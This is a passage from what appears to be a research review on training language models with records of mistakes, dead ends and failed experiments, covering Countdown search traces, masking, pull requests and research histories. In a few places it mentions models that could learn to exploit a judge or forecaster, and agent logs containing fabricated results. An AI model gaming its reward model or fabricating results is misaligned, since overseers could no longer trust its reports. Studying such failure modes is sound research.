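Edits to a manuscript can show when an author became more or less sure of a claim. *ScholaWrite* (2025) recorded the keystrokes of ten computer science graduate students writing conference papers in Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor. Each entry contains the text before and after an edit and a label for the writer's intention, such as "fluency" for correcting a misspelled word.

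If one of the students changed "proves" to "suggests", the record would show the edit and when it happened, but not whether a failed experiment, a supervisor's advice or a wish to sound modest prompted it. The researchers assigned the intention labels themselves, so a label is an informed guess about what the writer was doing. A model could learn how people revise sentences from ten writers in one field, but ten is too few for it to learn how often claims of a given kind turn out to be wrong.

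Mathematicians who work together online have to explain themselves to one another, so their discussions contain more of the reasoning, though a summary can still omit it. A model trained on the Polymath8 log's entry on the failed attempt of 16 June would learn what failed and when, but not why. The calculations were in blog comments, so a developer would need to join each log entry to the comments behind it. The combined text would show a proposal, the objections to it and the outcome, in the order the participants saw them.

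Another option is to write the reasoning into the proof afterwards. Frieder and colleagues recommend this kind of "motivated proof", and one of their examples contains a small dead end. It concerns a commutative ring, a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Suppose xʳ = 0 for some element x and some power r. The task is to show that 1 + x has an inverse, an element that gives 1 when multiplied by 1 + x.

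A typical textbook proof states the inverse, 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹, and checks that it works. The motivated proof has to find it. The only elements available are 1 and x, so it tries a general expression a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ. Multiplying this by 1 + x gives

a₀ + (a₁ + a₀)x + … + (aₘ + aₘ₋₁)xᵐ + aₘxᵐ⁺¹

For the result to equal 1, a₀ must be 1 and every other bracket must be zero, so the coefficients alternate between 1 and −1. But the last term vanishes only if aₘ is 0, and aₘ must be 1 or −1. There seems to be no solution until one remembers that xʳ = 0. If m = r − 1, the last term contains xʳ and vanishes whatever aₘ is.

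A reader of a proof that recounts a failed attempt learns what failed, why, and which unused fact solved the problem. But the writer reconstructed the search already knowing the answer. A collection of such proofs could teach a model to look for the cause of a contradiction, but not how often a promising approach fails, because every search in the collection succeeds.

The motivation a model gives for a proof can also be empty or unsound. Frieder and colleagues asked two models from 2024, o1-preview and Llama 3.2, for motivated proofs of five results. The models often added justifications that explained nothing, and sometimes reached the right construction by unsound reasoning. Llama 3.2 recognized machine-written proofs as unmotivated in only 3 of 15 trials, possibly because their length and chatty style resembled those of motivated proofs, while o1-preview did so in 13 of 15. The test was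 small and the models are old, but anyone who has a model add reasons to finished proofs needs to check that the reasons explain something.

Frieder and colleagues suggest getting more authentic material from transcripts of lectures and seminars, recordings of conference conversations, and studies that follow a project from start to finish. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the co-authors, has posted videos in which he talks through competition problems as he solves them. Lectures are easy to transcribe but may come long after the discovery. Conference conversations are more current, but the participants would have to agree to be recorded.

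### Laboratory notebooks and withdrawn papers

Laboratory science is harder to cover because much of the work leaves no trace on a computer. Gong and colleagues took all their histories from AI research, and name biology and physics as fields to try next. For *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) collected records of AI agents doing scientific tasks, and they plan a pilot with electronic lab notebooks to add work from physical laboratories. Lab notebooks feature in many arguments for process records, but they will remain a mostly hypothetical source of training data until such collections exist.

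Withdrawn papers are easier to get, because the preprint server arXiv normally keeps the earlier version available next to a comment that explains the withdrawal. The WithdrarXiv dataset, released in 2024, gathers more than 14,000 such papers with their comments. When a comment points to an error in a particular lemma, the paper and comment together give a model a confident claim and a specific reason to reject it. But many papers are withdrawn for reasons unrelated to whether their claims are true, such as a breach of arXiv's policies, so a developer would have to sort the comments first. Even the useful cases don't show how the author came to suspect a mistake.

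### Records made by AI systems

AI agents can log every search, file and experiment as they work, so their records can be far more complete than human ones. How much the records show about failure depends on how they were produced.

*IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) works backwards from finished papers and research proposals. One model, the Generator, starts from a broad question, searches the literature, takes notes, compares ideas and picks one, all without access to the final proposal. A second model, the Advisor, has the proposal and checks each step. It sends back any step that, for instance, reveals part of the final idea too early or cites a paper the Generator hasn't yet found. A cutoff date keeps later papers out of the searches.

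The resulting 1,170 records have a median of 134 messages each and include rejected ideas and the reasons for the final choice. In 688 of them, the Generator's chosen idea was close enough to the original that the Generator went on to write a full proposal, and the other 482 stop at the idea.

Guo warns that the records may be tidier than real research and contain too little unsuccessful exploration. This is likely because quality control rejects or repairs any record that strays too far from the known endpoint. The reasons for rejecting an idea are also untested, because the records end before anyone runs an experiment. A model could learn from them how to compare untested ideas, but not how often the chosen one fails in practice.

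Bansal and Balaji instead have agents work through tasks from the start. Their 558 records cover seven models on tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. Each step has fields for errors, what prompted any change of plan, and the agent's stated confidence. Where the agent states its confidence and the outcome is known, researchers can measure its calibration, which they can't do with commit histories.

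Most of the records are too short to show much of this. For the three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median record has two steps, and only 34.4% of records contain a change of plan. Some tasks are simple lookups, such as finding the molecular weight of aspirin.

The agent reached a conclusion in 99.7% of these records, although a judge model rated as successful only 87.3% of those it assessed. The instructions set out a workflow that ends with a conclusion, and the software encourages agents to finish after 15 steps and instructs them to finish after 25. A model trained on these records would get almost no examples of investigations that end with the question still open.

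*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) comes closest to recording attempts together with measured outcomes. AI agents turned 1,000 AI papers into research tasks by reproducing each paper's method and setting up tests of it. Other agents then tried to beat the reproduced method. An average attempt took 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments, 3.7 revisions of the idea and 6 of the method. The collection holds about 6,400 hours of this work, including the log of each experiment. Real test results determine every attempt's score.

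The tasks are a narrow selection, though. Lu and colleagues favored papers that take few resources to reproduce and whose main contribution is a measurable improvement, and they left out theory and papers that report a single finding. An agent therefore always tries to improve a score and never has to decide whether an effect exists. On a sample of ten tasks, agents beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts when they had its code and in 74% when they started from scratch. A model that estimated its chance of success from these final scores would put it at about three in four, far above the rate for researchers in the invented field of 100 hypotheses, even though many experiments within an attempt may fail.

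When an agent drops an idea, a complete log contains the test result the agent had just seen, so a model trained on the log can connect the decision to the evidence. Human records can lack this evidence, because a researcher may have dropped the same idea after a conversation that nobody wrote down. But the agent's confidence may be badly calibrated, and the logs can contain false results. Lu and colleagues removed fabricated examples from their records before using them for training.

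Collections with more material tend to give fewer reasons, and the ones with the best-documented outcomes come from AI agents or a single project.

| Source | Scale | Visible dead ends | Stated reasons | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits in *Seed-Coder* | 74 million commits | Only if someone links a change to its later removal | Sometimes, in the message | Merge status |
| Review comments sampled by Centellas-Claros and colleagues | 117,739 training pairs | Rarely | Sometimes, in the comment | No |
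| Research code from Gong and colleagues | 599 projects, 13,271 decisions | 11.5% of decisions abandoned, 12.1% superseded | No field for them | Whether a decision lasted, but not the test results |
| Drafts in *ScholaWrite* | 10 writers | Deleted or weakened text | Purpose of the edit only | No |
| Polymath8 log | One project | Yes, with notation for doubt | Brief; details in the comments | Yes |
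| WithdrarXiv | Over 14,000 papers | The withdrawn paper itself | Often, in the author's comment | Withdrawal, not always for an error |
| AI-made idea records from Guo | 1,170 records | Rejected ideas | Yes, but untested | No experiments |
| AI agents' records from Bansal and Balaji | 558 records | A change of plan in 34.4% of the strongest models' records | Field for what prompted a change | Mostly a judge model's verdict |
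| AI agents' records from Lu and colleagues | About 6,400 hours | 3.7 idea revisions per attempt | In the agent's log | Measured by experiment |

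## Experiments with artificial mistakes and dead ends

Real records seldom explain why an attempt failed, so researchers can instead generate failed attempts, usually with a program that solves puzzles. They then know which steps are wrong, can vary how many mistakes a model is trained on, and can train a second model on the same puzzles without the mistakes. Most later studies borrow their tasks or formats from two published in 2024. These experiments give the clearest causal evidence on learning from mistakes, but almost all of that evidence is about how often a model finds the right answer.

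### Search traces in a number game

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a set of numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18. A short search with one dead end could run like this:

1. 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30.
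2. 30 − 24 = 6, which leaves 36 and 6.
3. 36 − 6 = 30. This is not 18, so there is no solution here.
4. Go back to 24, 36 and 30.
5. 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12.
6. 30 − 12 = 18. Goal reached.

A model trained only on correct solutions would see steps 1, 5 and 6.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 puzzles and ran simple search programs on them, using 12 strategies. The programs skipped branches that looked unpromising, so only 57% of the search traces reached a solution, although every puzzle had one. The researchers then trained two models of 250 million parameters from scratch, one on these traces and one on the best solution to each puzzle. On puzzles with new sets of numbers, the model trained on best solutions solved 25.73%. The model trained on traces solved 51.27%, even though its training data contained about 215,000 fewer correct solutions.

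Further training on the model's own successful searches added about 5 points, and reinforcement learning added about 6. The improved models also solved roughly 36% of a sample of training puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve, so they were doing more than copying their examples.

In a follow-up, *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) used known solutions to repair failed searches. When their model failed on a training puzzle, a program replaced one of the model's steps with the next correct step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The failed attempts before that point usually stayed in the text. After training on the repaired searches that succeeded, and then RL, the model solved 75% of puzzles with familiar targets and 73% with new ones, compared with 65% and 66% for Stream of Search with the same RL.

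The repaired traces are good for teaching a model to play Countdown, but they are an odd way to teach it to handle uncertainty. A program with access to the answer inserted the correct step, which looks like a discovery even though nothing in the earlier failures pointed to it. The researchers also kept only successful traces, so every failure in this training data eventually leads to success.

Neither study measured confidence or abstention. Gandhi and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained a path to the target. Their original data included about 215,000 failed searches, which could have helped teach a model to report that it was stuck. But the search program wrote "Goal Reached" only when it succeeded, and failed traces ended without any statement that the puzzle was unsolved.

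### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, put the correction immediately after the mistake, whereas a Countdown trace can continue for pages before it returns from a bad choice. They generated school-style word problems in which some quantities depend on others. In one, the number of daypacks in a film studio depends on the number of messenger backpacks there. A solution with a mistake starts to define the number of daypacks before working out the number of messenger backpacks, gives a marker that means "go back", and then works out the messenger backpacks.

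At each step, the program inserted a mistake with a fixed probability, and it could insert several in a row. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems. The table shows each model's average accuracy across all the tests, in percent, and its accuracy on one of the hardest, where problems took 23 operations to solve. The training problems for that test took at most 15. "Masked" means the researchers left the wrong steps out of the training loss.

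| Chance of a mistake at each step | All tests | All tests, masked | Hard test | Hard test, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 5% | 93.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

Raising the rate of mistakes in the training data improved results all the way to 50%. A model trained at a 20% rate backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At that rate, a correct step is still four times as likely as a mistake, so a model that writes the most likely continuation will usually get the step right. The model may have learned how often solutions in its training data go wrong, since log loss encourages this, but its answers don't reflect that frequency.

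The mistakes had to be real ones, at least when they were frequent. Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the program took a later step of the correct solution and presented it as a mistake. Sometimes that step would have been valid where it was inserted. Average accuracy still rose to 95.5% with a 10% rate of these mistakes, but it fell to 74.6% with a 50% rate, far below the accuracy of the model that had seen no mistakes. Abandoned ideas in a research history may also be valid, so treating them all as wrong could harm training.

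Adding the skill after pretraining was harder. Ye and colleagues first tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With mistakes at 20% of steps, different LoRA settings gave average accuracies from 85.2% to 92.9%, and the best barely beat the model pretrained without mistakes. Updating all the weights gave 96.9% but took as many tokens as the original pretraining. These results support the claim that a small adjustment to the weights is not enough, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that corrections belong in pretraining.

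Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025), in *RetrySQL*, found the same pattern with database queries. They inserted out-of-order steps, each followed by a correction, into the reasoning steps for 9,135 queries, and continued pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on the result. Accuracy was up to 4 points higher than with the same training without mistakes. Training with LoRA again failed to teach the skill.

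Both studies came close to measuring confidence. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states of a model that had seen only correct solutions. The classifier predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had just started a wrong step, the classifier detected the error about 60% of the time. Raczkowska and colleagues found that their model gave its most likely token a lower probability, on average, before a correction than after it.

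So a model's internal states and token probabilities both contain information about its errors. But neither study had the model estimate how likely its final answer was to be right, or compared such estimates with accuracy, so they don't show whether training on mistakes improved calibration. They also didn't test abstention. Detecting an error was much easier than fixing it. When Ye and colleagues used the classifier to make the model retry suspect steps, accuracy on one hard test rose only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on mistakes raised it to about 95%.

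### Whether to train on the wrong steps

Leaving tokens out of the loss is called *masking*. The model still reads the masked tokens, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the loss as

L = −Σₜ mₜ · log P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is everything the model has written before it. The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in a wrong answer and 1 for the rest.

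In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, masking made no difference on average. When mistakes were rare, it raised accuracy by a few points on the hard test in the table, but on a matching test with the question placed last, it lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 78.5% at the 5% rate. With LoRA, however, masking limited the damage.

Many later methods still mask the mistakes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) treats a model's wrong beginning as fixed context and trains only on the continuation that recovers from it. *Structured Reasoning* masks a wrong first answer but trains the model to criticize and revise it. Masking makes sense when a model already reasons well and the mistakes are its own, since training on them could reinforce them.

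Masking has a drawback for teaching uncertainty that these accuracy tests can't detect. A model can still learn to recognize a wrong step that has already appeared in the text, because the correction after it counts towards the loss. But it gets no practice in predicting how often the next step will be wrong. In the invented field where 80 of 100 hypotheses are false, masking the false ones would leave the model with little evidence of how common they are. None of these studies compared the calibration of masked and unmasked models.

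In *Structured Reasoning*, the training example ends after the critique if the first answer was right and otherwise continues with a revision. No example ends with the model saying that it found an error it could not fix.

Learning to predict corrections may not teach a model to correct its own errors. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a pilot study, trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on verified corrections of wrong reasoning. The models became better at predicting corrections on new problems but did not reliably recover from errors more often, and their general accuracy sometimes fell. The test used only 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the models already answered 86–92% of them correctly before the training. The study did not measure confidence or abstention.

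### Backtracking with a search at test time

A model can also learn to flag a wrong step and leave the rest to a search program. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this self-backtracking in *Step Back to Leap Forward*. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on 500,000 Countdown examples. Half were correct solutions, and the other half each contained the start of a correct solution, one wrong step and a marker that meant "backtrack". The wrong steps included bad choices, arithmetic errors and numbers that weren't in the puzzle, and the researchers masked them all.

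When the trained model faces a new puzzle, a program samples several continuations, for example 32, and keeps those without the marker. For some of those with the marker, it goes back one step and has the model try again. It then picks the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability per token.

With this search, the smaller model solved 73.5% of puzzles with familiar targets, compared with 28.6% for a model that was trained only on correct solutions and wrote a single answer. This gain combines the effects of the backtracking data and the search. When the model trained on backtracking data also wrote a single answer, it solved 28.9%, so the data alone added only 0.3 points. For the larger model, the data alone lowered accuracy from 34.0% to 27.6%.

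Most of the gain appeared even when the program never backtracked. Sampling 32 continuations and choosing among those without the marker gave 70.7%. This suggests that the marker works as a filter, which would make it a crude yes-or-no measure of confidence. Yang, Zhu and colleagues didn't report how often the marker appeared after wrong steps or after right ones, so its reliability is unknown. They also didn't test abstention, which the program isn't designed for because it always returns the best-scoring candidate, however poor.

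After one round of training on correct answers from the search, the model's accuracy without search rose by about 40 points. So flagging wrong steps can help produce good training data, even if examples of wrong steps help little by themselves.

### When traces beat correct solutions

A model that writes out its dead ends uses far more computation than one that writes only a solution. The solutions-only model might do just as well if it used the extra computation to make several short attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two approaches on Countdown and Sudoku with equal computation. They also corrected an imbalance in the earlier comparison by training the solutions-only model on just the 285,000 Countdown puzzles that the search program had solved.

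They estimated the cost of writing N answers of T tokens each as

cost = N · L · (c·T + d·T(T + 1)/2)

where L is the number of layers in the model, d is their width and c is a constant that depends on the model's design. The second term grows with the square of T because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. For one trace of 4,096 tokens, this term is about eight times as large as for eight answers of 512 tokens.

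With equal computation, the solutions-only model did better in Countdown at every amount tested, and the model trained on search traces did better in Sudoku. The Countdown result is consistent with that of Gandhi and colleagues, who gave each model one attempt. In Countdown, a search trace did better than a single short answer, but worse than the several short answers that the same computation could produce.

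Training on traces hurt performance in Countdown partly because the model copied the search program's behavior. It tended to take many wrong turns on the same puzzles where the program had, while the model trained only on solutions solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. The program solved only 57% of its puzzles, which also limited how many the model trained on its traces could solve. Increasing the model's size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve performance with traces, but steadily improved it with solutions.

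The traces also included steps that the model could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues cut one intermediate step from each line of search, the retrained model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102, roughly matching the solutions-only model.

The search program produced better training examples for Sudoku than for Countdown, because it solved about 98% of the boards, and Sudoku also requires a much deeper search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, but a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and one wrong guess can invalidate the cells filled after it. To test the effect of depth, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles into one, which narrowed the gap and sometimes reversed it. When they started each Sudoku board with ten more cells filled in, the advantage of traces shrank for the larger of two models, with no clear result for the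 smaller.

Traces also need a consistent order. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained small models to find the shortest route through a network. Some traces followed one route as far as possible and revised it when a shorter one turned up. These were about 75% longer than efficient traces, but models trained on them were more accurate for the same number of training tokens. Models trained on traces that explored in random order, or on efficient traces with every step written twice, did worse than models trained on the original efficient traces.

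Alberghi and colleagues explain this by "next-token confidence", the average probability the model gives to the tokens it writes, which was highest for the orderly long traces. The term is misleading because this average measures how predictable the text is. A model can give each token a high probability and still finish with the wrong route, and the study didn't compare next-token confidence with the chance of a correct answer.

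The comparison changed again after RL. The Countdown model trained on traces solved nearly 70% of puzzles, more than the program it had copied. The model trained only on solutions got much better at its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones helped less. *BODHI* (2026) tested backtracking directly at 2,500 maze positions where a model could reach the goal only by reversing its last move. RL raised the average probability of reversing from 6% to 17% in one model and from under 1% to 15% in another, compared with versions trained to imitate, so both still usually failed to backtrack.

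Qin and colleagues measured only whether puzzles were solved, and their equal-compute comparison assumes that someone can check every answer with no added effort. The solutions-only model got credit if any of its attempts was right. When they took its most common answer instead, making many attempts was barely better than making one. A researcher with 64 conflicting answers to an open question has no one to check them. Good confidence estimates would be most useful in that situation, which this comparison leaves out.

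### What solvable puzzles leave out

Suppose two models each solve 51 of 100 Countdown puzzles. On the other 49, one writes that it found no solution, and the other gives a false equation with complete confidence. Both have an accuracy of 51%, but the first makes no false claims, while the second has a Brier score of 0.49 if it claims certainty every time.

The second kind of behavior does occur. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a model that had to make 275 using arithmetic. After more than 50 failed attempts, it wrote that (97 + 66 + 51 + 38 + 37) − (3 + 3 + 3) equals 275, but the total is 280. The model had explored, checked and backtracked, but it did not report that it had no answer.

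Training only on solvable puzzles doesn't reward a model for saying that it can't find an answer, because giving up is always a false refusal. Researchers also can't calculate abstention recall unless they add puzzles with no solution.

*TSLM* (2026) tested models on 100 unsolvable puzzles from the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24. Its own model writes its search as a branching tree instead of one long text, and stops when no branches remain. It correctly ended without a solution on 97 of the puzzles. Three comparison models that wrote ordinary sequences of text, one of them trained with RL, recognized none as unsolvable. One of the three failed to give an answer three times, but only because its trace ran too long. The 97% is abstention recall, so it doesn't measure how often the search also ends without a solution on puzzles that have one.

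Training models directly to detect unsolvable problems has had more modest results. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025), it raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's detection rate for unsolvable logic puzzles from 36.0% to 47.3%.

However, even an unsolvable Countdown puzzle has a definite answer, because a model can prove that there is no solution by trying every search path (1,152 with four numbers). Dead ends within a puzzle are equally certain. The numbers 36 and 6 can make only 42, 30, 216 or 6, so a player who needs 18 should give that branch a probability of zero.

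Failed experiments rarely justify such certainty. Take a hypothesis with a 20% chance of being true, and a test that misses a true hypothesis 40% of the time and wrongly confirms a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the hypothesis is true is

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

The researcher should halve their confidence and perhaps run a better test. A model that had learned about failure from Countdown would have seen only failures that rule out a branch completely.

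The same game could be a better test if researchers mixed solvable and unsolvable puzzles and cut each search short. The model would have to state how many branches it had ruled out, how likely a solution was among the rest, and which branch to try next. Failed traces like the 215,000 from Gandhi and colleagues would then be useful training examples, if researchers added the ending that the search program left out.

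## Training on real code histories, research decisions and failed experiments

A rejected code change or a failed synthesis might have worked after a small adjustment, unlike a dead end in Countdown. Several groups have trained models on records of real work, which contain failures of this kind. The models usually got better at the task in the record, such as fixing a bug or predicting a researcher's next step. None of these studies compared calibration or abstention between matched models trained with and without real histories. The two that used the most data also removed the rejected work before training.

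### Pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change to a program, stored with its review comments, any revisions and the maintainers' decision to accept (*merge*) or reject it.

For *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) assembled 24 million pull requests from public GitHub activity between 2015 and August 2024, with their discussions, review comments and intermediate commits. They kept only the merged pull requests. For training, they selected bug fixes linked to an issue (a report of a problem). The model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received the issue and the relevant code files, reasoned about them and wrote a fix. Its input did not include the reviews or intermediate commits.

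RL then scored each fix against the one the maintainers had merged:

reward = −1 if the format is wrong, otherwise the similarity of the two patches (0 to 1)

This reward discourages abstention. If an issue is too vague for the model to locate the bug, a reply asking for more information contains no patch, so it would presumably count as wrongly formatted and score −1. A wild guess in the right format scores at least 0. The model therefore does better by guessing at any level of confidence, whereas under the rule from Kalai and colleagues it does better by guessing only when its confidence is above a stated threshold. A correct fix that looks different from the merged one also scores poorly.

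The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. It wrote 500 patches for each issue, and a selection procedure used tests to choose which one to submit, so the score depends on the selection procedure as well as the model. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned a second copy on worked solutions that Llama wrote for the same pull requests. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than this copy on SWE-bench and improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics, while the fine-tuned copy got worse on those tasks on average. Because both copies learned from the same pull requests, the experiment compares training methods and can't show what the histories contributed.

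After RL, the model also began to reconsider its assumptions. In one trace, it examines a suspicious line, decides that the line is not the problem and looks elsewhere. Its RL prompts contained no developers' dead ends, and the reward depended only on the final patch. So backtracking in a model's reasoning doesn't show that it learned from recorded dead ends.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, started from 16.4 million pull requests. They classed 4.0 million of these (24.5%) as noise because nobody had merged or approved them, which makes sense for teaching correct edits. But these pull requests also record abandoned changes, and even if bots wrote many of them, the rest would far outnumber the 1,500 or so abandoned decisions in ResearchTrails.

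They did keep review comments, about two per pull request, but put them at the end of each training example, after the description, the linked issue, the original code and the final edits. If a reviewer asks what happens when a list is empty and the author adds a check, the model reads the check before the question. It therefore gets no practice in revising code after an objection.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter programming model on 2 million of the remaining pull requests and then fine-tuned it to locate and fix bugs. They compared it with models that had the same fine-tuning but were first trained on different data, or on no additional data. The table shows the percentage of issues each model solved on SWE-bench Verified and on a smaller set, SWE-bench Lite.

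| Data before fine-tuning | Verified | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 11.3 |
| Pull requests prepared in an older way, 17.4 billion tokens | 20.4 | 15.7 |
| New preparation, Python only, 3.8 billion tokens | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| New preparation, 12 languages, 17.7 billion tokens | 30.6 | 24.3 |

Real records clearly helped, but most of the gain depended on how the researchers prepared them. With the Python data, switching back to the usual diff format cut the Verified score from 27.8% to 24.4%, and leaving out the linked issues cut it to 25.7%. The researchers did not test removing the comments, putting them before the edits, or including rejected changes.

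One part of the fine-tuning comes close to training abstention. Wei and colleagues found in early experiments that a model shown only files that needed editing learned to edit every file it was given. Zhu and colleagues addressed a similar problem by adding 21,864 examples with irrelevant files or passages of code, taken from another model's mistakes. For an irrelevant file, the correct response was "No changes needed". Adding these examples raised the Verified score from 27.4% to 30.6%.

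The model thus learned to leave some files alone, but every example also included code that needed a change, so it never had to recognize an issue it couldn't fix. When Zhu and colleagues ran a version of the model as an agent, pull-request training reduced its empty patches from 16.6% to 14.3% of issues. They count this as an improvement, which it is if the model could have fixed those issues. An empty patch would be the better response to an issue that nobody could fix from the information given.

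The model solved 30.6% of the Verified issues when it always chose the most likely next token, but when it made ten varied attempts, at least one was right on 41.5%. This hints that the model could sometimes write a correct patch but was more confident in a wrong one. Zhu and colleagues didn't run this test on a model without pull-request training, so it isn't clear whether the training made this problem better or worse.

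### Research decisions

The ResearchTrails histories include abandoned work. Gong and colleagues used 125 of these histories to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict a project's next research decision from the earlier ones. They made three training examples from each project, starting from its first decision, its first two and its first three, for a total of 375.

A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each prediction from 0 to 4. It gave up to 2 points for naming the right part of the project and up to 2 for the right kind of action. The judge rated details such as numbers and product names separately, and these didn't count toward the total. The scoring instructions include these examples, in which AdamW is a type of optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training:

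| What the researchers did | Prediction | Part | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Replace the optimizer | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Compare AdamW with the current optimizer before choosing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Replace the optimizer with AdamW | Replace the tokenizer with BPE | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Increase batch size to 128 | Decrease batch size to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

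In the second row, a proposal to test AdamW before adopting it loses a point because the researchers adopted it straight away. The score measures agreement with what they did, whether or not it was wise, so a correct prediction earns the same score even if they dropped the idea a month later.

Qwen3-8B scored 1.03 before training. SFT raised this to 1.20 after three passes through the data (*epochs*), and further passes didn't help. RL, with the same score as the reward, raised it to 1.51. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both the rewards and these scores, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. But a second judge, Claude Opus 5, also gave higher scores after RL (1.64) than after SFT (1.33). The model's decisions still didn't closely match the researchers'. When Gong and colleagues had a model write decisions that were deliberately wrong but related to the real ones,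 the first judge gave them 2.39 on average, higher than the 1.51 it gave the trained model.

The model's score plateaued at epoch 3, but its perplexity on held-out projects kept falling. Perplexity is based on log loss, and it falls when the model gives more probability to what the researchers actually did. Suppose that in a certain kind of project, researchers add a dataset 60% of the time and a new metric 40% of the time. If a model moves from 90% confidence in the dataset to 60%, its average log loss drops from 0.98 to 0.67. Its top prediction is still the dataset, so its score doesn't change. SFT may therefore have kept improving the model's probabilities after the score stopped rising, although some of the drop in perplexity could come from learning how the descriptions are worded.

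RL instead rewards each prediction by its score, so the model does best by always predicting the dataset. Gong and colleagues don't report perplexity after RL, so the training that raised the score from 1.20 to 1.51 could also have made the model's probabilities less accurate.

A separate experiment, which involved no training, tested what the histories add beyond finished papers. Claude Opus 5 read the histories of 19 projects and wrote general guidance, which the researchers call *skills*. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then predicted decisions in 134 other projects with this guidance in its prompt. For comparison, Opus 5 also wrote one set of guidance from final papers alone and another from the same histories with the decisions in random order.

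| Guidance in the prompt | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| From final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| From shuffled histories | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| From histories in order | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

Guidance from ordered histories beat guidance from papers by an average of 0.286, and guidance from shuffled histories by 0.266. The shuffled histories contained the same decisions, including the abandoned ones, but guidance from them was hardly better than none, so most of the benefit came from the order.

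This supports keeping records in chronological order, but the test favors that order by design because the task is to predict what comes next. Much of the guidance describes how projects are usually organized. For example, one rule is that a project with data but no way to score results will probably define a measure next. A model can apply that rule without any information about which ideas fail. The guidance also lists whether a decision will last among the things that nobody can infer so early in a project.

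Gong and colleagues didn't repeat these two comparisons by training versions of Qwen on papers or shuffled histories. Their evidence that order matters comes from experiments with prompts.

### Experiments with measured results

A ResearchTrails history shows what researchers decided but rarely how the experiment turned out. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 records that include the result. Each record describes a change to how a small language model is trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule, and how much the change helped or hurt. Only 114 of the changes helped. The researchers ran these experiments for the study, drawing on a library of known techniques, so the records have real outcomes but don't follow the history of an actual project.

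They gave this experience to Qwen3.8-27B in several ways, had it propose changes for new training tasks, and ran the proposals. The table shows the average gain for conventional language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. A negative number means the proposals made the models worse on average.

| How the model used the records | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Not at all | −7.9 |
| Fine-tuning on all 300 proposals | −12.2 |
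| Fine-tuning on the 114 successes | −23.0 |
| All 300 records in the prompt | 4.0 |
| RL with forecasts based on the records | 17.1 |

Fine-tuning probably failed in part because the model learned to imitate each proposal without being given its result, so it couldn't distinguish the 186 unhelpful changes from the helpful ones. Removing the unhelpful changes from the training data didn't fix this, though it also left far fewer examples. Putting the records in the prompt gave the model the result of each change, and its proposals became useful. Prompting also helped a diffusion language model, but neither kind of fine-tuning made that model's average gain positive.

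The most successful method uses a second model, GPT-6 Sol, as a forecaster. It predicts the gain from each new proposal using past records in its prompt, and RL trains Qwen to make proposals with high forecasts. Qwen could learn to make proposals that the forecaster overrates, so Lin and colleagues paused the training three times, ran some of the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the actual results to the forecaster's prompt.

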